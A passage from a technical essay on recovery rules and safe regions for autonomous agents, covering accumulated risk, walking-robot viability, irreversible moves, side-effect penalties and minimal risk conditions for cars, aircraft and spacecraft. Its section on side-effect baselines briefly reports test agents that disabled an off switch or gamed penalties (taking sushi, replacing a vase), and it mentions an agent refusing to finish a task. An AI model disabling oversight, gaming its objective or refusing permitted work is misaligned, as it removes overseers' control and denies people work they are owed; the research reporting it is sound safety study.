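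Suppose instead that the current always runs the same way, but the crew does not know which. The probability of going left is then 1 in half of the possible worlds and 0 in the other half, and the same is true of going right. Each channel contributes −.25 to the correction, so the test gives a chance of recovery of only .5. At a safety level of .9, the test would reject the trip, although the true chance of recovery is still 1 because there is a harbour on both sides.

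The correction is so large because it counts all uncertainty about where a move leads, even when every possible destination is equally safe. The proof in the 2012 paper also contains an exact correction, which multiplies each deviation by the chance of recovery from the corresponding state. This exact correction is zero for the raft, but using it would require calculating how the return policy performs in each possible world, which planning in an average world was meant to avoid.

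Moldovan and Abbeel note that their method can impose several constraints at once, each at its own safety level, so an operator could use both rules together. For example, the operator could require a .98 chance of reaching some safe region and a .70 chance of getting home.

### Why a list of safe states may not be enough

Moldovan and Abbeel argued that safety is a property of policies, and that removing unsafe states and actions does not guarantee it. In their counterexample, two policies begin with the same action in the same state. One then alternates between two actions and is safe at a level of .8, while the other repeats a third action and is certain to end in a state it cannot leave. Whether the first action is safe therefore depends on what the agent does afterwards and how often.

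Listing several safe regions does not remove this difficulty. Suppose a rover makes trips across thin ice from its base, with a 5% chance on each trip of falling through and being lost. Its chance of surviving is about 81% over four trips and about 77% over five. A safety level of .8 therefore permits four trips but not a fifth, although every trip crosses the same ice. A list of permitted states and actions would have to allow all of the trips or none. More safe regions on the far shore would not help, because a rover that has fallen through cannot reach them.

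The difficulty disappears at a safety level of exactly 1. The rover is certain to recover, whenever the recall comes, if it takes only actions whose every possible outcome leaves recovery certain. Any other action lowers its chance below 1 if the recall might come just afterwards. The rule therefore needs only the set of states from which recovery is certain. The control engineers Moldovan and Abbeel criticised worked with bounded disturbances, so they could aim for such guarantees. But where some chance of failure is unavoidable, as on the simulated Martian terrain, a rover required to be certain of recovery cannot go anywhere.

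For lower safety levels, the remedy is to make the remaining risk part of the state. Let $q$ be the chance of recovery that the agent must still preserve, which starts at δ. Before each action, the agent assigns a new value $q'(s')$ to each possible next state. The action is permitted if the agent can choose these values so that

$$\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,q'(s')\ge q \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0\le q'(s')\le v(s').$$

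The required chance then never falls on average, and the true chance of recovery is never below it. So whenever the recall comes, the agent's overall chance of recovery is at least δ. The agent always has a permitted action, because it can follow the best return policy and set each $q'(s')$ to $v(s')$.

On the ice, the rover starts with $q=.8$. A lost rover has no chance of recovery, so the chance must be higher if the trip succeeds. After one successful trip, the required chance of recovery, $q$, rises to .8/.95, or about .84, and after four it is about .98. A fifth trip would raise it above 1, so the rover must stay put. When the state includes $q$, being at the base with $q=.8$ is a different state from being there with $q=.98$, and a set of these enlarged states can describe the rule exactly.

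This requires one more continuous variable, and therefore a much larger grid. Without that variable, a planner that reapplied a level of .8 before each trip would approve every trip, even though the rover's chance of surviving a hundred of them is about 0.6%. Risk can build up in this way in Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, which replans after every step with the same δ.

### When the agent does not know which region is reachable

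Moldovan and Abbeel's problem of the upper and lower roads home remains when the agent can choose among several safe regions. Suppose a self-driving car must leave a mountain junction by one of two roads, each leading to a village with a safe car park. A landslide has made one road fatal, and the car does not know which. One of the villages is always reachable, but the car has only a .5 chance of arriving whichever road it takes. It is therefore still necessary to require a single return policy.

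The car and the raft both have a .5 chance of reaching each of their two regions, yet the raft is certain to reach one of them and the car is not. This is because the raft's crew finds out which channel the raft is in before having to head for a harbour, whereas the car has to head for one region before the uncertainty is resolved. A third region would help the car if it were reachable in both worlds, such as a lay-by at the junction where it could wait.

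Information would also help. Suppose the car's camera picks out the open road correctly nine times out of ten, so that following it after one look gives a .9 chance of arriving. If the errors are independent, taking the majority of three looks raises the chance to about .97, and of five looks to about .99. To meet a safety level of .98, the car should therefore look five times before setting off.

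To plan in this way, the agent must treat its belief as part of the state. It updates the belief after each observation, and its return policy may depend on both its position and its belief. The enlarged problem is a Markov decision process with known probabilities, so the earlier results for chance apply to it. A return policy that depended only on position could not use the camera's information, because the car is at the same junction whatever the camera shows.

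The number of possible worlds grows quickly, however. In one set of simulations, Moldovan and Abbeel gave every unseen square of a map one of five possible heights, so ten unseen squares have almost ten million possible combinations. Because the heights are independent, the agent can store its belief about each square separately, but a planner still has to consider the many things the agent might see on its way. Tracking beliefs makes the return policy more capable, but the hard cases are still difficult to solve. Moldovan and Abbeel remark that their hardness result is unsurprising, since similar *partially observable* problems, in which the agent cannot observe the full state, were already known to be NP-hard.

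Planning in the average world takes much less computation, but it can be badly wrong. For example, the only way to safety might be through a gate that is equally likely to be permanently locked or permanently unlocked. In the average world, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get through eventually. In reality, its chance is .5 however often it pushes. Moldovan and Abbeel use a counterexample of this type to reject planning in the average world alone. Their correction for uncertainty lowers the estimated chance from 1 to 0, which is too pessimistic but errs toward caution.

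### Evidence from walking robots

Adding safe regions cannot extend the recoverable set beyond the viability kernel. If one target already makes nearly the whole kernel recoverable, more regions can add little. Research on walking robots suggests that this can happen when failure means a fall and the target may be standing still or walking at a chosen speed.

In *The Boundaries of Walking Stability*, Zaytsev, Wolfslag and Ruina (2018) studied two simple models of a two-legged robot walking forward in a vertical plane. Both treat the robot as an inverted pendulum, with the hip swinging over the foot on the ground, and describe its state only by the speed of the hip at the middle of a step. In one model, the robot chooses how hard to push off and how long a step to take. In the other, it chooses the length and timing of the step. They computed every combination of speed and next action from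 which the robot could avoid falling for a given number of steps, and every combination from which it could reach a target within that number. In these models, a robot that can avoid falling can usually reach the target, and a robot that can reach the target can usually do so in two steps.

*Controllability and viability*, an earlier conference abstract by Zaytsev and Ruina, reports an even closer match. For a similar pendulum model with a fixed target speed, the states from which the robot could avoid ever falling were the same as those from which it could reach the target. It could do so within two steps from most of these states, and from all of them once the researchers set a minimum step duration. They concluded that a walking controller need not plan more than two steps ahead. They also argued that the match would hold for nearly any target and nearly any two-legged robot, but their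 computations covered only the simple model.

In *Capturability-Based Analysis and Control of Legged Locomotion*, Koolen (2011) analyses how many steps a robot needs to stop. A state is *N-step capturable* if the robot can stop in at most $N$ steps without falling. The analysis uses the *instantaneous capture point*, the spot on the ground where the robot would have to put its foot immediately to come to rest over it. For a model whose hips stay at a constant height $z_0$, this point is ahead of the hips by a distance equal to their speed divided by $\omega_0=\sqrt{g/z_0}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If the hips are one metre high and moving at one metre per second, the capture point is about 32 centimetres ahead of them.

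The capture point moves away from the foot faster and faster, so the robot has to step after it in time. Let $d_N$ be the largest distance between foot and capture point, measured just after a step, from which the robot can still stop in $N$ more steps. If its steps are at most $l$ long and at least $\Delta t$ apart, then for a robot with point-like feet

$$d_N=(d_{N-1}+l)\,e^{-\omega_0\Delta t},\qquad d_0=0.$$

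The table gives the results for a robot with hips one metre high that can take steps of up to one metre, at least 0.32 seconds apart.

| Steps allowed | Largest distance (m) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 98% |
| Unlimited | 0.58 | 100% |

Each additional step helps less than the one before. Two steps cover most but not all of the distance, which roughly agrees with the pendulum results. Koolen's thesis hypothesises that nearly all human walking and running is three-step capturable, and that the two-legged robots demonstrated by then probably never needed more than two steps. It also argues that the gap between the states from which a robot can stop and the full viability kernel is small for typical legged systems, because it is hard to imagine a person who can avoid falling but can never stop. This is a plausibility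 argument, and the thesis does not measure the gap.

In these models, the robot's physical abilities make a larger difference than being allowed to take many steps. If the robot in the table needed twice as long for each step, the limit would fall from 58 to 16 centimetres. For one example state, Koolen calculated the area of ground where the robot could put its foot next and still eventually stop. The area was 0.62 square metres with point-like feet, 1.65 with feet of ordinary size, and 2.21 when the robot could also lunge with its upper body.

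The match between stopping and surviving does not hold for passive walkers, which have no motors. Some can walk indefinitely but cannot stand still. If standing is the only accepted target, these walkers have no recoverable states, even though their viability kernel is not empty. Their walking cycle plays the same role as the loop between L and M, and someone would have to accept the cycle itself as a safe region for its states to count as recoverable.

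In the pendulum models, a target is a speed that the robot may reach anywhere on the ground, so "standing still" already includes a separate safe state for every spot where the robot could stand. Requiring the robot to return to one particular spot would be much stricter wherever the ground contained drops it could not climb back up. These results therefore show that additional targets add little once the first target is this broad, which does not mean that a single home state is nearly as good as several safe regions. The pendulum studies also left out disturbances, so their robots could not benefit from a second region in the way the raft does.

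Additional targets matter much more when the robot must use fixed controllers. In *Viability, task switching, and fall avoidance of the simplest dynamic walker*, Patil, Dingwell and Cusumano (2022) simulated a two-legged walker that can choose how hard to push off but not where to put its foot. They computed its viability kernel with the shrinking algorithm on a grid of about 43 million points, and the set stopped changing after 18 passes. The kernel contained about 97%, by area, of the states from which the walker could take even one proper step.

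They then gave the walker a simple controller that chooses each push-off to bring the next step as close as possible to a target speed. With the best target speed, the walker settled into steady walking from only about 56% of the kernel. With a constant push-off, it did so from at most about 8%. But five speed controllers with different targets, which individually covered between 8% and 54% of the kernel, together covered more than 99.99%.

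The five controllers also let the walker return to its original speed after a disturbance. Patil and colleagues simulated two large disturbances that put the walker in states its current controller could not handle. In both cases, the walker switched to another target speed, reached a state its original controller could handle, and was back at its original speed within three steps. It took many more steps to settle fully into its usual gait. The intermediate speeds helped the walker recover even though it did not need to stay at any of them.

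A single speed controller covers little more than half of the kernel here because it follows one fixed formula. In the pendulum studies, one target can be nearly enough because Zaytsev and the other researchers let the robot choose the best possible action at every step. For a robot that relies on fixed backup controllers, adding a safe region with its own controller can make many more states recoverable, even if a perfect planner could have reached the original region from all of them. The simulated walker has no noise in its muscles or motors and cannot fall sideways. Patil and colleagues expect that enough noise in the push-off would make it fall from some states inside the kernel.

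## Moves between safe regions that cannot be reversed

An agent can obey the recovery rule at every step and still end up with only one safe region it can reach. In the ten-state example, the rule allows the agent to travel from H through 1, 2 and 3 to C because it can reach at least one listed region throughout, but the number it can reach falls from three to one.

| Where the agent is | Listed regions within reach | Number |
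|---|---|---|
| H or 1 | H, B, C | 3 |
| 2 or B | B, C | 2 |
| 3 or C | C | 1 |
| L or M | none | 0 |

The moves from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to L each put one more safe region out of reach. They are *one-way moves*, after which the agent can no longer reach some safe region that it could reach before. The recovery rule forbids only the move from 3 to L, because it puts the last region out of reach. If people were wrong to consider C safe, perhaps because it floods in spring, an agent that has gone there cannot reach another safe region.

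### How regions drop out of reach

When the agent knows where every action leads, the number of regions it can reach never rises, because it could already reach any region that is reachable from its next state. Under the recovery rule, an agent that can reach $p$ regions at the start can therefore make at most $p-1$ one-way moves.

Every one-way move is irreversible, because an agent that could go back could still reach the safe region it lost access to. But some irreversible moves don't make the agent lose access to any safe region. For example, the agent cannot return to 3 after moving to C, but C was the only safe region it could still reach from 3.

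*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) distinguishes two ways of undoing an action whose outcome is uncertain. A plan weakly reverts the action if it might return the agent to the original state from each possible outcome. It strongly reverts the action if it can end only in the original state and that state stays reachable whatever happens along the way. A recovery rule with a high safety level needs something close to strong reversion, because a plan that only weakly reverts an action could have a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning the agent.

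Two states belong to the same group if the agent can travel from each to the other. In the example, H and 1 form a group, as do 2 and B, and L and M. An arrow runs from one group to another if a move leads from the first to the second. The arrows cannot form a cycle, because the agent could then travel between any two groups on it, and they would be a single group. If there are finitely many groups, an agent that keeps following arrows must end in a final group, which it cannot leave. C is the only final group that the recovery rule lets the agent enter.

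Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, call an area in which one can travel freely a *port*, and the transitional states outside the ports *rapids*. They show that the one-way moves between these areas can form any directed graph without cycles. They imagine a small submarine among bowls of water connected by tubes. It can move freely within a bowl, but the current in the tubes is too strong for it to return. A single move can therefore put any number of regions permanently out of reach. The ten-state example is a chain, so the agent loses one region at a time. If a hub led to nine final regions instead, the first move out of it would rule out the other eight.

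An agent that ignores these losses tends to drift towards a final group. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) concludes that agents that are never returned to the start inevitably get stuck if they cannot completely avoid irreversible hazards. The risk builds up, as it does for the rover on thin ice. This conclusion assumes that the risk persists. An agent whose risk per step falls fast enough as it learns may never get stuck.

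### Keeping several regions within reach

One remedy is to require at least $r$ of the $p$ listed regions to stay reachable. *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (2025) studies this type of requirement for safety constraints in general. Setting $r=1$ gives the ordinary recovery rule, and setting $r=p$ means every region must stay reachable. In the ten-state example, $r=2$ permits H, 1, 2 and B, while $r=3$ permits only H and 1, the same two states that the home rule allows.

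A computer can check that at least two of six regions are within reach by counting the reachable ones, without checking each of the 57 combinations that satisfy the rule. In *Steering with Contingencies*, Lishkova, Ong and colleagues (2026) enforce the rule with only $p+1$ constraints on the controller. They tested it on a simulated aircraft flying between buildings towards one of six runways. The aircraft hit an obstacle under the original controller but reached the chosen runway under the filtered one. When they required two runways to stay within five seconds' reach, the aircraft took a path that kept a second one available. Requiring one runway within 3.5 seconds allowed a more direct path. When they cut the landing time so much that the aircraft could no longer reach its original runway, the filter switched to another.

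With the time limit, the number of reachable runways can rise again after it falls, because an aircraft can fly towards a runway until it is back within five seconds' reach. The simulations included no wind or other disturbances, and the guarantee assumes that at every moment some action satisfies all the constraints.

That assumption fails at a fork where the agent cannot wait. Suppose the crew of the raft drifting towards the island now has a good rudder and can choose either channel, but still cannot stop or go back upstream. Above the island, the crew can reach both harbours, so every state there satisfies the rule with $r=2$. At the island, the crew must choose one channel and lose access to the other harbour, however well it steers.

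Engineers can find such traps in advance by applying the shrinking algorithm to the states with at least $r$ regions within reach. The algorithm deletes the stretch of river just upstream of the island, then the stretch before that, and so on until it reaches the last place where the raft could tie up. Under the corrected rule, the crew can wait there forever but can never continue to a harbour. If the river has nowhere to tie up, the crew cannot follow the rule anywhere on it.

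The same conflict arises whenever the destination is a final region. The agent in the ten-state example can never enter C under $r=2$. The stability theorem of Lishkova and colleagues requires that at least $r$ targets, including the chosen one, be reachable from the chosen target. A spacecraft that cannot take off again must eventually give up every landing site but one.

For spacecraft, engineers therefore try to delay the loss. *Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization* (2025) plans paths that keep several landing sites within reach for as long as possible, so the vehicle can examine the terrain in more detail before choosing. *HALO* (2023) adds a minimum and maximum number of sites and looks for new ones to fill the list. For a vehicle that must land, the most sensible use of the rule seems to be to keep $r$ high early in the descent and let it fall to 1 at the end.

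The count also depends on how people listed the regions. If somebody listed two bays of the same car park separately, those bays alone would satisfy $r=2$, but a single flood could close both. The rule adds protection only if the regions are unlikely to become unusable together.

### Ranking regions and charging for their loss

People may care more about which regions remain than about how many. *HALO* scores landing sites by desirability and gives them up in a set order. A stricter ranking rule would forbid the agent from losing the highest-ranked region it can still reach. If H ranks first in the ten-state example, the agent must stay in H and 1, as under the home rule. If C ranks first, the agent may go to C and lose both other regions. A strict ranking protects only one region at a time. This is enough if people are sure which region is best and that it will remain usable.

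Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each region lost. Going from H to C loses two regions, so at 10 points per region the penalty is 20 points. The trip is then worthwhile for a job in C worth 25 points but not for one worth 15. Because the number of remaining regions never rises, the total penalty depends only on where the trip starts and ends, so the agent cannot avoid it by taking smaller steps.

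If the agent is penalized for giving up a safe region, it can still do so when there is a good reason. But a large enough reward outweighs any penalty, including the one for giving up the last region, and people often specify rewards badly. It is safer to keep the recovery rule as a fixed limit, so that the agent can always return to at least one region, and to penalize only the loss of the others.

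### Penalties for lost reachability

Researchers developed a broader version of this charge to prevent side effects, which are changes that an agent makes unnecessarily while doing its task, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, first define how reachable a state $y$ is from a state $x$:

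$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi E\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If the discount $\gamma_r$ is 1, $R$ is the best probability of ever getting there. A lower discount also counts delays as losses. The *relative reachability* penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

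$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

This is the average loss of reachability over all $|\mathcal S|$ states in the model. The agent's reward falls by $d$ times a weight that its designers choose.

Krakovna and colleagues object that yes-or-no rules don't account for the size of a loss, whether the rules require a way back to the start or to a safe region. Under such a rule, an agent that has irreversibly broken one of a hundred vases has no further reason to spare the rest. In one of their tests, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing it aside and pushing it into a corner both made the starting state unreachable, but only the corner trapped the box. An agent with a yes-or-no penalty took the shorter route and trapped the box, regardless of which baseline the penalty used. An agent with a relative reachability penalty pushed it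 aside.

However, relative reachability does not distinguish good states from bad ones. In the ten-state example, the agent can reach all ten states from H. If the baseline is staying at H and there is no discount, the penalty is .4 in state 3, .8 in state 4 and .9 in both C and F. The safe region C therefore has the same penalty as failure. Its penalty is even higher than that of state 4, where failure is unavoidable, because the agent can still reach F from state 4 and F counts as an option.

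Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value. If H, B and C share all the weight equally, the penalty is the fraction of those three regions lost. This gives two-thirds in C and 1 in L, M, 4 and F, which matches a fixed penalty for each region lost.

The baseline, the state the penalty compares the world with, can also cause problems. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent with a discounted penalty earned its reward by saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back. Some versions of the agent with this baseline also disabled an off switch. A *stepwise* baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at only the latest step, avoided both the sushi and vase problems.

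In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent opens a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The penalty applies when the agent opens the door, whatever it does next, so the agent has no reason to close it. They recommended comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, although that baseline had caused the problem with the vase on the belt.

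The method in the 2020 paper rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. In environments without randomness, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The paper also tests a reward for being able to return to the start. This reward worked when the agent could walk around a vase, but it prevented no side effects in three environments where the task required an irreversible move. The exact future-task method prevented all side effects in two of those environments. It ran out of memory in the third, where a neural network approximation reduced the average from 3 side effects per run to about 1.

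In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) scaled up a related penalty, attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Measuring these changes for a single randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects in large simulated worlds. But Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method had no principled way to choose the penalty's weight and no guarantee about how often harm would occur.

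### Asking a person first

Designers can make the agent ask a person before each one-way move instead of setting a penalty for these moves in advance. Under the recovery rule, an agent in a known world asks at most $p-1$ questions per trip. In the ten-state example, it would ask at most twice, before going from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3.

The agent must recognise a one-way move before making it. With a reliable map, it can compare the regions within reach before and after the move. Without one, it can use a method such as that in *Learning to Undo* (2025), which estimates, for each action in each state, how often the agent returns to that state within a set number of steps. This can mislabel reversible moves as one-way, because an agent with no reason to go back seldom does, even when it could. The method also can't detect a real one-way move until the agent has made it.

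*Revisable by Design* (2026) assigns reversibility classes in advance to the actions of AI agents that use software tools. One class contains actions that change nothing in the outside world, and another contains actions whose effects have no acceptable remedy. An agent could ask for approval before every action in the second class. But a fixed label can mislead because an action's reversibility can change. For example, deleting a file is reversible only while a backup exists.

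The agent also needs somewhere to wait for the answer. In the ten-state example, it can wait in H before the first one-way move and in B before the second. The raft's crew would have to ask at the last mooring above the island, because if they asked at the fork, the answer might come too late.

### Desirable states and lasting safety

Even with plenty of time, a person may find the question hard. Heitzig and colleagues show why with a classification they developed for managing the climate and other parts of the Earth system. They call desirable states *sunny* and the rest *dark*. The system follows a default course unless people intervene, and they call this intervention *management*.

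The *shelters* $S$ are the largest open set of sunny states from which the system stays in the sun forever by default. The *manageable region* $M$ is the largest open set of sunny states in which management can keep the system forever, so it closely resembles the viability kernel. The *upstream* $U$ contains every state from which management can take the system to a shelter. The definitions allow for small disturbances, which must not push the system out of these sets or put the shelter out of reach. Three further regions follow:

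| Region | Definition | Can it stay in the sun forever? | Can it reach a shelter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glades $G$ | states outside $S$ with a sunny route to $S$ | with management | yes, without entering the dark |
| Lakes $L$ | $M\cap U$ without $S$ and $G$ | with management | only through the dark |
| Backwaters $W$ | $M$ without $U$ | with management | no |

Suppose only F is dark in the ten-state example, and by default the agent stays where it can and otherwise drifts towards F. Then H, B and C are shelters, and 1, 2 and 3 are glades. The loop between L and M is a backwater, because the agent needs management to survive there and cannot get back to a shelter.

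Heitzig and colleagues identify five dilemmas:

| Dilemma | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Glade | a more desirable or flexible state that needs management | a shelter |
| Lake | staying in the sun without interruption | lasting safety after a passage through the dark |
| Port | keeping more of the state space within reach | a more desirable place with no way back |
| Harbour | staying in the sun without interruption | a better or more flexible place beyond the dark |
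| Dock | staying in the shelters without interruption | a better or more flexible shelter beyond an unsafe stretch |

The port dilemma is the choice an agent faces before a one-way move to somewhere better. Heitzig and colleagues note that flexibility matters most when people are unsure what they will want or be able to do later. The $r$-of-$p$ rule favours flexibility, while the ordinary recovery rule leaves the choice open until only one region remains.

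A lake is a set of states that management can keep desirable, but from which the system can reach a region that stays desirable without management only by passing through undesirable states. A lake can therefore exist only if the system can survive those undesirable states. If they count as failures, such as crashes, the recovery rule forbids the crossing. It also keeps the agent out of the lake unless somebody has accepted part of the lake as a safe region. This is sensible for crashes but may be too strict for a temporary hardship.

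The system cannot remain in some lakes, so people must also decide in time whether to cross the dark to a shelter or stay in the sun by some other route. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management*, call this a *pressing lake dilemma* and compare it to that of ducklings going over a waterfall that splits into two streams, with only a moment to choose a side.

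Heitzig and colleagues illustrate the lake dilemma with a model of two plant types that compete for a field, each changing the soil to suit itself. When the less productive type dominates, a permanent limit on harvesting keeps yields acceptable. Temporarily protecting the other type would eventually give good harvests without a limit, but only after a period of poor ones, and the field could not then return to its earlier state. The dilemma depends on which harvests people count as acceptable. If they lower the minimum from .65 to .45 in the model's units, the lake becomes a second shelter, where the field can stay without any limit on harvesting.

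## Specifying and certifying safe regions by hand

The recovery rule depends on a list of safe regions, which people have to write by hand for most machines. An engineer names a place or condition where the machine could safely remain during a problem, then calculates how far the machine can be from it and still be guaranteed to stay safe.

### What a designer has to settle

A safe region has to lie outside the failure set, and the agent needs some means of staying in it. A parked car needs only its handbrake, but a hovering drone needs working motors, a charged battery and sensors that measure its drift. Agents often retreat because something has broken, so staying in the region should not depend on the broken part. For example, a drone with overheating motors can't retreat by hovering.

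No real machine can stay anywhere forever, so designers usually specify a holding time long enough for help to arrive or for the danger to pass. A drone that can hover for ten minutes can wait for another drone to clear the landing pad, but not for a technician who is an hour away.

The region must also remain safe under the disturbances expected there. A car with all four wheels locked stays put on a slope if the tangent of the slope's angle is below the friction coefficient. The limit is about 35 degrees on dry asphalt, where the coefficient is about 0.7, and about 6 degrees on ice, where it is about 0.1. A car park on an 8-degree hill is therefore safe when dry but not when icy.

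The agent also has to tell when it has arrived. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide pulls onto a shoulder 3 metres wide. If it stops in the middle, it has 55 centimetres to spare on each side. Engineers can allow for measurement error by shrinking the region by the largest possible error, but if the car's position estimate can be wrong by a metre, nothing is left of this region. The car would need a camera that can detect the edge of the lane, or a wider place to stop.

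Finally, people have to be able to take over. A car could sit in a road tunnel for days without coming to harm, but it would block ambulances, and a recovery truck might struggle to reach it. Designers must decide whose safety counts, who may restart the machine, and what that person has to check first.

### Where an automated car may stop

Carmakers call the accepted end state a *minimal risk condition*. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard that defines levels of driving automation, describes it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car may stop in its current path, leave the active lanes or return to its depot, so the home state is only one of several options.

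| Stop | What the car still needs | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | brakes | traffic from behind |
| On the shoulder | brakes, steering, a view of the next lane, a free shoulder | traffic passing close by |
| At the nearest parking spot | nearly everything, perhaps for minutes | driving on with a fault |
| At the depot | nearly everything, for the whole way back | driving even further with a fault |

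A damaged car usually needs more of its functions intact to reach the better places. If the list includes all four, the car has somewhere to go at most levels of damage, whereas a car that had to return to its depot would have no acceptable option after losing its steering.

The standard also specifies who must bring the car to a stop. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over and is responsible for reaching a minimal risk condition. At Levels 4 and 5, the car must be able to reach that condition by itself. A Level 3 car that can pull onto a shoulder only where one exists is still Level 3. SAE International also describes a separate vehicle function that brings the car to a controlled stop if a fault completely disables the automated driving system.

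Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a fully automated vehicle performing this manoeuvre must stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, although it may brake harder after a severe failure. From 20 metres per second, braking at 4 metres per second squared takes 50 metres, twice the distance needed at the 8 metres per second squared used in the earlier example. The vehicle may leave this stopped state only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. An operator may also ask a stopped vehicle to creep to a better place nearby at up to 6 kilometres per hour.

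*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) kept these definitions and added rules for cars that park themselves. Such a car must go directly to a minimal risk condition when it detects misuse or damage. A driver may then end that condition by driving the car manually.

A worldwide regulation on automated driving is close to taking effect. UN News (2026) reported in June that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules had approved two instruments. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and EU members, while the other is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. The United Nations (2026) sent the binding text to governments on 30 July as draft Regulation No. 185. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth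 of the participating countries object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

The UN draft uses the term *mitigated risk condition* but does not specify where the vehicle should end up. It instead requires manufacturers to make a documented case that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Possible examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

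This flexibility makes bad stops harder to count. Manufacturers must report failures to reach a mitigated risk condition. But according to an SAE proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), this requirement covers neither stops in an unsafe location, a term the regulation doesn't define, nor conflicts with other road users during the manoeuvre. Manufacturers must still report significant safety events, but a car that stopped just past a blind bend without causing a crash might never be reported.

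### A pullover that injured a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which also hit her. The taxi stopped with her trapped underneath. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7 miles per hour. Cruise also called this a pullover manoeuvre. Exponent, an engineering firm hired to investigate, found that the taxi's software had mistaken the crash for a side impact.

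Stopping in the lane and stopping at the roadside are both ordinary minimal risk conditions, and the roadside is usually better. Here, the taxi did further harm by moving from the lane to the roadside. Its software could not determine whether the move was safe because it had not detected the person under the car.

The EU rules similarly require the vehicle, after a crash, to aim to stop and then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. An engineer who reads this as "stop, then clear the lane" could repeat the mistake. After any collision with a person, it seems safer to leave the car where it first stops until somebody has looked underneath. The car would block the lane, sometimes unnecessarily.

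### Landing sites and safe modes

An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its safe regions are on the ground. US flight rules already contain a version of the recovery rule. They require pilots to fly high enough that, if an engine fails, they can make an emergency landing without undue danger to people below.

The landing sites an aircraft can reach depend on its height and the wind. A light aircraft that glides 9 metres forward for every metre it descends can travel 9 kilometres from a height of 1,000 metres in still air. At an airspeed of 35 metres per second, the glide lasts a little over four minutes. A headwind of 10 metres per second reduces the distance to about 6.4 kilometres, and an equal tailwind increases it to about 11.6. A field 8 kilometres away is therefore within reach with the tailwind but not with the headwind.

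Similarly, twin-engine airliners must stay within a set flying time, on one engine, of an adequate airport. The basic US limit is 60 minutes, but regulators approve longer limits, such as 180 minutes, for aircraft and airlines that meet stricter reliability requirements. Airlines also check the weather forecast at these airports for the period when the aircraft might need them, so the list of usable airports changes from flight to flight.

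Choosing between sites takes time as well. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese over New York. The captain considered two airports before landing on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. In later simulator tests for the accident investigation, pilots who turned towards a runway at once reached it in about half of the runs. The one run that included a 35-second delay for assessing the situation failed. An engineer computing the recoverable set should therefore include the time the agent needs to choose a site.

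Spacecraft retreat to a *safe mode*, which is a way of operating rather than a place. The computer typically switches off instruments it doesn't need, turns the solar panels towards the Sun, keeps a radio link to Earth open and waits for instructions. The craft keeps moving along its orbit, but it has power and a steady temperature. Engineers can then take over. If its path is clear, the craft may be able to wait for weeks.

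Safe mode can still fail if its controller is wrong. The Japanese satellite Hitomi broke up in March 2016 after its safe mode fired thrusters to stop it from rotating. Engineers had loaded incorrect thruster settings, so the firing made the satellite spin faster until parts of it, including its solar panels, broke off.

Waiting can also be the wrong choice. The probe New Horizons went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its only pass by Pluto, and engineers had it working normally again within three days. A pause during the flyby would have lost unrepeatable observations. For the flyby, they set the computer to carry on after a fault if it could. Stopping halfway can also be a poor default for software, as when a language model agent refuses to finish a task it has begun.

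### From a named place to a certified set

To make "hovering at this spot" a usable safe region, control engineers must determine how far from the spot a drone can be, and how fast it can be moving, and still be certain to remain safe. They do this with a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that falls as the system settles. For example, a marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so it stays in the bowl if it starts with too little energy to reach the rim.

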